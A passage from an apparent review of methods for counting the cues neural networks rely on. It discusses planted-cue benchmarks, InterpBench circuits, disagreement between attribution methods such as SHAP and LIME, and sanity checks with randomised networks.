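Binz and colleagues trained separate networks under three conditions and used the Gini index to measure how unequal the feature weights were. When the features came in order of importance, the limited network put nearly all its weight on the first. When every feature pointed in a known direction but the order was unknown, it gave them nearly equal weights. With neither kind of information, it used a range of unequal weights.

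Without the penalty on description length, networks trained in the first two conditions at first favoured the same heuristics but later used more varied weights. Neither knowledge of the cues nor training alone was therefore enough to produce a consistently frugal policy, which required both a limit on complexity and a reliable order of cues. An equal-weight policy also had a short description, although it uses every cue.

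Large networks with plenty of data may be less frugal. People save time and effort by looking up fewer cues, but parallel networks process many cues at once. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* cites a parallel network model that computes a weighted average without a long series of steps. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, prove that take-the-best and tallying correspond to weighted regressions with infinitely strong priors. Models with weaker priors, between these extremes and ordinary regression, performed better. A network that learns mainly to be accurate would therefore tend to use every informative cue to some degree.

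### Conflicts in images and games

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues set shape against texture by making pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always classified the pictures by shape, while standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet more often classified them by texture. Training the same kind of network on images with randomised textures shifted its choices towards shape. Later experiments showed that the preference also depends on how the training images are cropped and distorted, so it is not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

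These pictures show which property has more influence on the network's choice, but not whether the network ignores the other. A network that gives texture 51% of the weight and shape 49% would choose texture every time the two were equally clear. Measuring how much each contributes would also require weakening them gradually and separately. "Texture" is also a broad category, since a network that combines small pieces of elephant skin from all over the picture uses one kind of cue in many places.

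Agents that learn to play video games by trial and error allow a similar test, because an experimenter can edit one object in the scene. Atrey, Clary and Jensen did this with Atari games in 2020 to check explanations based on *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the screen that seem to matter to the agent. If a map highlights a gap in a wall of bricks, a viewer may conclude that the agent is aiming for gaps, which predicts that it will respond similarly when the gap is moved. Atrey and colleagues found that such explanations often failed when they changed the scene, and recommended using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

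Editing one object at a time, like reversing one cue at a time, can miss cues that substitute for each other. An agent that turns when it sees either of two enemies will still turn after the experimenter removes one. If an edit changes the agent's first action, every later screen may also be different, so the final score reflects many decisions. To count the cues behind one decision, the experimenter should restore the same game state before each edit, change objects singly and in groups, and compare only the next action.

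## Checking the methods on networks whose cues are known

Every method described so far returns a number for any network, but for an ordinary trained network the correct number is usually unknown. Researchers therefore also test the methods on networks whose relevant cues they fixed in advance. This is difficult because planting a cue in the data doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. Most existing tests also check which cues a method ranks highest, not how many it counts.

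A network trained on the eleven-cue rule "any yes" could score well without depending on any cues, since always outputting yes is right on 99.95% of the 2,048 possible inputs. The correct count therefore has to come from the trained network, not from the rule that labelled its data. This is easy with eleven yes/no cues, because one can run the network on all 2,048 inputs, store the outputs, and look up which subsets are sufficient. For any one input, there are only 3¹¹, or 177,147, ways to choose a subset to hold fixed and set the other cues. To test a method, someone could train a network for each threshold from 1 to 11 and plot the method's counts against the exact ones, which would be a harder test than most published benchmarks.

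### Planted cues in tables

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on tables with 20 columns, of which five or six determine the class and the rest are noise. It computes each column's correct share of the attribution from the formula that generated the labels, so these shares are right only if the network learned that formula. To reduce the risk that it didn't, the paper scores only the rows that the network classified correctly, roughly 840 to 920 out of 1,000, but a network can reach the right class in the wrong way. Also, the five or six columns are those that matter across the whole table, and a single decision may need fewer if one column has an extreme value that outweighs the others.

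*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the first problem by defining its models with explicit formulas, so the correct attributions follow from the model. But they are correct relative to a particular baseline, and a method that uses another baseline can fail the test without being wrong.

*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) plants cues that are harder to find, including pairs that matter only in combination. In one dataset with four relevant cues among as many as 2,048, only one method placed more than 60% of the relevant cues in its top four. The best performers were random forests, a statistical filter called mRMR, and LassoNet, a network that learns to drop cues. The first two don't explain a neural network. The benchmark also scores each method's top *p* and top 2*p* cues, where *p* is the true number of relevant ones. This tests only how well a method ranks cues,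 because the number of relevant cues is supplied.

### Photographs and reviews with planted signals

Planting a cue in natural data is harder because the original cues remain available. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) examined an earlier benchmark in which the background of each photograph perfectly matched the animal in it. They found that a network could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both, although the benchmark's designers had assumed that the network used only the background.

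Their remedy has two steps:

1. Keep each photograph's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. If *r* is 0.5, the original photograph carries no information about its new label.
2. Alter the photograph according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to the positive ones only.

A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0.5, a network that gets 95% of new photographs right must be using the alteration.

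Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, with watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, or changes in brightness or hue as the planted signal. Seventy exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all of the attribution for these networks should have fallen inside the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. When the region covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP, put 69% of the attribution there, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods also did better on images with a watermark than on images where its absence was the reason for the decision.

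One test used beer reviews with random labels. Every "a", "an" and "the" was changed to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were otherwise random, the network must have used these articles to classify over 97% of reviews correctly. Its attention mechanism weights the words before combining them, and people often read such weights as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but got only 8.6% of the weight, so a count of the most heavily weighted words would mostly have included words that carried no information about the label.

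This experiment establishes where the relevant cues are, but not how many the network uses. In a review with ten articles, any one of them reveals the label, so the network might use only the first or count all ten. Watermarks are ambiguous in the same way, since a network may recognise one from a single corner.

*Rationale models*, which select some words and classify the text from those alone, did much better. All but one selected the articles almost perfectly. But Zhou and colleagues had trained them to select a set share of the words, between 7% and 15%, so the models didn't have to determine how many to select. In another version, only the articles in one half of each review indicated the label, and some models selected uninformative articles while missing informative ones.

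### Removing known parts from synthetic birds

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, use drawings of birds made from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. They measure each part's true importance from the network's behaviour, as the drop in output when they remove that part. One test uses silhouettes of the birds, and another uses time series made from the silhouettes' outlines. The framework also includes training examples with missing parts, so that the network is trained on inputs with such gaps.

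The third test uses a table with three cues between 0 and 1 and the rule

0.5 sin(π*x*₁/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x*₂/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x*₃/2) > 0.6.

Here a cue's true importance is the change in output when its value falls by one hundredth.

The table gives some of the results. *Similarity* is the sum, over all cues, of the smaller of each cue's true and reported shares, so 1 is a perfect match. The ranking score for images is about 0.5 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one.

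| Method | Images: similarity | Images: ranking | Time series: similarity | Table: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | not tested | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | not tested |

No method did well everywhere, and on images LIME came last by one measure and first by the other. The gradient's near-perfect score on the tabular data is weak evidence of its general quality, because the change in output over a tiny step is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients measure the change from a baseline of zero, so they may have scored lower because they measure a different quantity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that SHAP may have failed on time series because it treated each of up to 1,251 moments as a separate cue.

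As with "any yes", removing one part at a time can miss parts that substitute for each other. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, the "true" importance of each is zero.

Similarity doesn't measure the count either. Suppose a decision depends on one cue, and two methods each give that cue half of the attribution. The first method gives the other half to a second cue, while the second method spreads it evenly over ten other cues. Both have a similarity of 0.5, but their effective numbers of cues, calculated as the inverse of the sum of squared shares, are 2 and 3.6. The benchmark could have tested counts. For example, when all three cues in the table are 1, the rule requires the first cue and either of the others, so the smallest sufficient subset has two cues.

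### Transformers with known circuits

For circuits, the answer key has to list internal parts. A program called Tracr can compile a short algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer, which makes the circuit known by construction. But most of the resulting weights are zero, so a search that works on such a network may fail on a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used the compiled networks as templates for training more realistic ones. Their training combines three requirements:

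1. The network must give the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. When a part inside the planned circuit receives the value it had on another input, the answer must change exactly as it does in the template.
3. When a part outside the planned circuit receives such a value, the answer must not change.

Without the last requirement, parts outside the circuit affected the output even though the networks answered correctly. The collection has 86 small transformers, including one for a simplified version of the name task from GPT-2 Small.

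Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of the networks. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked edges in the circuit above edges outside it. ACDC, which removes edges one by one, did best overall. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Edge attribution patching without integrated gradients did poorly, possibly because the gradients in these networks are very small.

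These scores cover every possible cut-off, so they don't measure whether a method finds the right circuit size. If 10 of 100 edges belong to the circuit, a method that ranks those 10 at the top gets a perfect score, even if its usual threshold would keep 4 edges or 40.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true. When they replaced parts with their average values, only parts in the circuit mattered, but when they used zeros, other parts mattered too. However, researchers widely distrust zeros as replacements. In the model for the name task, each part of the planned circuit corresponds to a whole layer with four attention heads, so the circuit can't be used to check how many heads are needed. The models are also tiny, and each performs a single task.

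Training a network to contain a chosen circuit often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to extend the collection with 30 more programs. One program took too long to compile, and in 21 cases the trained transformer didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on held-out inputs, which left eight new models. Without the check on held-out inputs, most of the new models would have been labelled with circuits they didn't implement.

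### How much the methods disagree on ordinary networks

When the cues a network uses are unknown, researchers can still compare methods with each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same prediction conflict. They then compared six attribution methods on tables, news items and photographs. Their simplest measure is *feature agreement*, the share of the top *k* cues that two methods have in common.

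Two methods can agree often by chance when *k*, the number of top inputs compared, is a large share of the total. One dataset has seven columns, and *k* was five. Two random choices of five columns out of seven always share at least three, and share 71% on average. For news items, *k* was 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text, so chance agreement is about 25%. One of the better pairs of methods, gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, reached 61%. Stricter measures gave much lower figures. For most pairs, under 10% of the top words were the same word at the same rank.

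On photographs, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top regions. The pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on whether the cues are regions or pixels. That may be right, but the region and pixel results also came from different methods, which could explain the difference.

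Later studies found similar patterns:

- *PLEX* (2025) compared a new method for text classifiers based on language models with LIME. The two picked the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50%. The overlap then rose as the lists grew longer, which *PLEX* interprets as a growing consensus. Some rise is inevitable, since lists that include every word agree completely.
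- *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports agreement within a method but not between methods for models of student data.
- *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) combined several kinds of model to predict credit risk. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten cues, but LIME's first choice was only eleventh under SHAP.

None of these comparisons measures disagreement about the number of cues, because each fixes the length of the lists beforehand. Two methods could list the same five cues in the same order while one puts 95% of the attribution on the first cue and the other divides it almost equally among all five. Their feature agreement would be perfect, but their effective numbers of cues would be about 1 and 5.

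### Different questions and wrong answers

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Suppose a network computes 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 10. The gradients are 3 and 1, which ranks cue 1 first. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 3 and 10, which ranks cue 2 first. Both rankings are correct, because a small change in cue 1 has more effect than an equal change in cue 2, but cue 2 contributes more to the total. SmoothGrad agrees with the gradient here, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero agree with the gradient times the input. Krishna and colleagues found the same two groups on their tabular data, where methods agreed strongly within each group and disagreed strongly between groups. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), which covers many more trained models, also found that gradients and SmoothGrad disagreed least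 on tabular data.

Correlated cues can change the count. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between methods to how they handle interactions and correlated cues. Suppose cue 2 is always a copy of cue 1, and the network uses only cue 1. A Shapley value computed by varying the cues independently gives cue 1 all the credit. One computed in a way that preserves their correlation gives each cue half, because either one is enough to predict the output. The first calculation therefore counts the one cue that the network uses, while the second counts the two cues that are informative about its output.

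*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compares feature counts from SHAP and VoTE-XAI for 268 correct alerts about attacks on mobile networks. VoTE-XAI finds minimal subsets of features that provably guarantee the alert. The model was an XGBoost ensemble of 100 decision trees, not a neural network.

| Dataset | Cues available | Cues with a positive SHAP score | Cues in a minimal sufficient subset |
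|---|---|---|---|
| General network traffic | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| Control signals between phones and the network | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| Session management | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The gap doesn't show that either method is wrong. Under "any yes" on the all-yes input, all eleven cues have positive Shapley values, but any one of them is enough to produce the decision. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also counted every positive score, however small, to avoid missing anything. A modest threshold would have lowered the SHAP counts.

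Their results contain a better candidate for an error. In alerts about one kind of port scan, the total number of bytes appeared in about 92% of the minimal subsets, but its average SHAP score was about zero. Even this discrepancy could be legitimate, because a proof covers every value the cue could take, while SHAP averages over typical ones. Perhaps only an unusual number of bytes would cancel the alert. Changing the number of bytes in real alerts, first within its usual range and then beyond it, could test this.

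Using trees made these proofs practical. Finding one minimal subset took about two milliseconds, compared with hours for the neural network that classified traffic signs. The ratio of SHAP counts to minimal subsets might be quite different for a neural network.

A method is wrong when its result doesn't meet the method's own definition. If it reports that six cues are sufficient, but a permitted change to the others reverses the decision, the report is false, whatever other methods find. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that most subsets found by sampling are not strictly sufficient, though the anchors method doesn't guarantee strict sufficiency. When there are few cues, one can also compare Shapley estimates with exact values, although even exact values can give credit to irrelevant cues.

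### Randomised networks

Even when a network's cues are unknown, one can check whether a cue count depends on anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The other trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them. If an attribution map hardly changes, it can't explain what the original network learned.

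Gradients and GradCAM, which scores regions using the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector that uses no network.

After randomisation, integrated gradients' ranking of pixels was unrelated to the original ranking when the scores kept their signs, but stayed similar when the signs were removed. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero in any network because it matches the baseline, so an image of a handwritten digit with 150 lit pixels out of 784 can have at most 150 nonzero scores. The usual concentration measures also ignore the signs, so they use the part of the map that changed least. A low effective number of cues might therefore describe the image more than the network, and anyone reporting one should also calculate it for a randomised network.

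Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a random network may respond to it too, so similar maps for the trained and random networks could both be right. They therefore built pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the correct object for each network and gave a different map for a random one. They also point out that passing the test is weak evidence, since a method can respond to the weights and still attribute the decision to the wrong cues. If a method that counts cues gives a similar count for a random network, that is a reason for caution but doesn't prove the method wrong, because two networks can depend on the same number of cues.

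### Random subsets, repeated runs and fresh inputs

A reported subset should also be compared with random subsets of the same size. For "best cue first" on the all-yes input, only one of the eleven cues is sufficient by itself, so a randomly chosen cue is sufficient 9% of the time. For "majority", any six cues are sufficient, so the count of six is correct, but naming six particular cues as the reason would be arbitrary. If smaller random subsets are also sufficient, the search has overcounted.

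If the experimenter repeats the analysis and changes only the random samples inside a method, the network is the same, so any variation in the count is noise. If the search order changes, the method may return a different minimal subset, and the experimenter should report the smallest one found. Changing the order can also expose tie-breaking artifacts, as it did on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Retraining from another random start produces a different network, which may really use other cues. When Zhou and colleagues trained the network on the beer reviews eleven times, with only the articles in the first half informative, those articles got 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. The first network's clean pattern of attention to the informative articles didn't persist across the other trainings. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026)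 cites similar instability in SHAP and integrated gradients, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures it by the overlap between the top 5% to 25% of cues in networks that perform about equally well. Claims about a design or training method need to hold across retrainings, unlike claims about one trained network.

Finally, the count should hold on inputs not used to find it. A search that tries many subsets will keep some that passed by luck. If each candidate preserves the decision in 90% of altered inputs and the experimenter tests it on 20 of them, it has a 12% chance of passing all 20, so about 12 of every 100 such candidates will pass every test. Testing the chosen subset on a few hundred new altered inputs would reveal the true rate. To make a claim about the network's decisions in general, the experimenter also needs new original inputs,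 such as photographs or texts that nobody used to choose the threshold, the replacement value or the unit.
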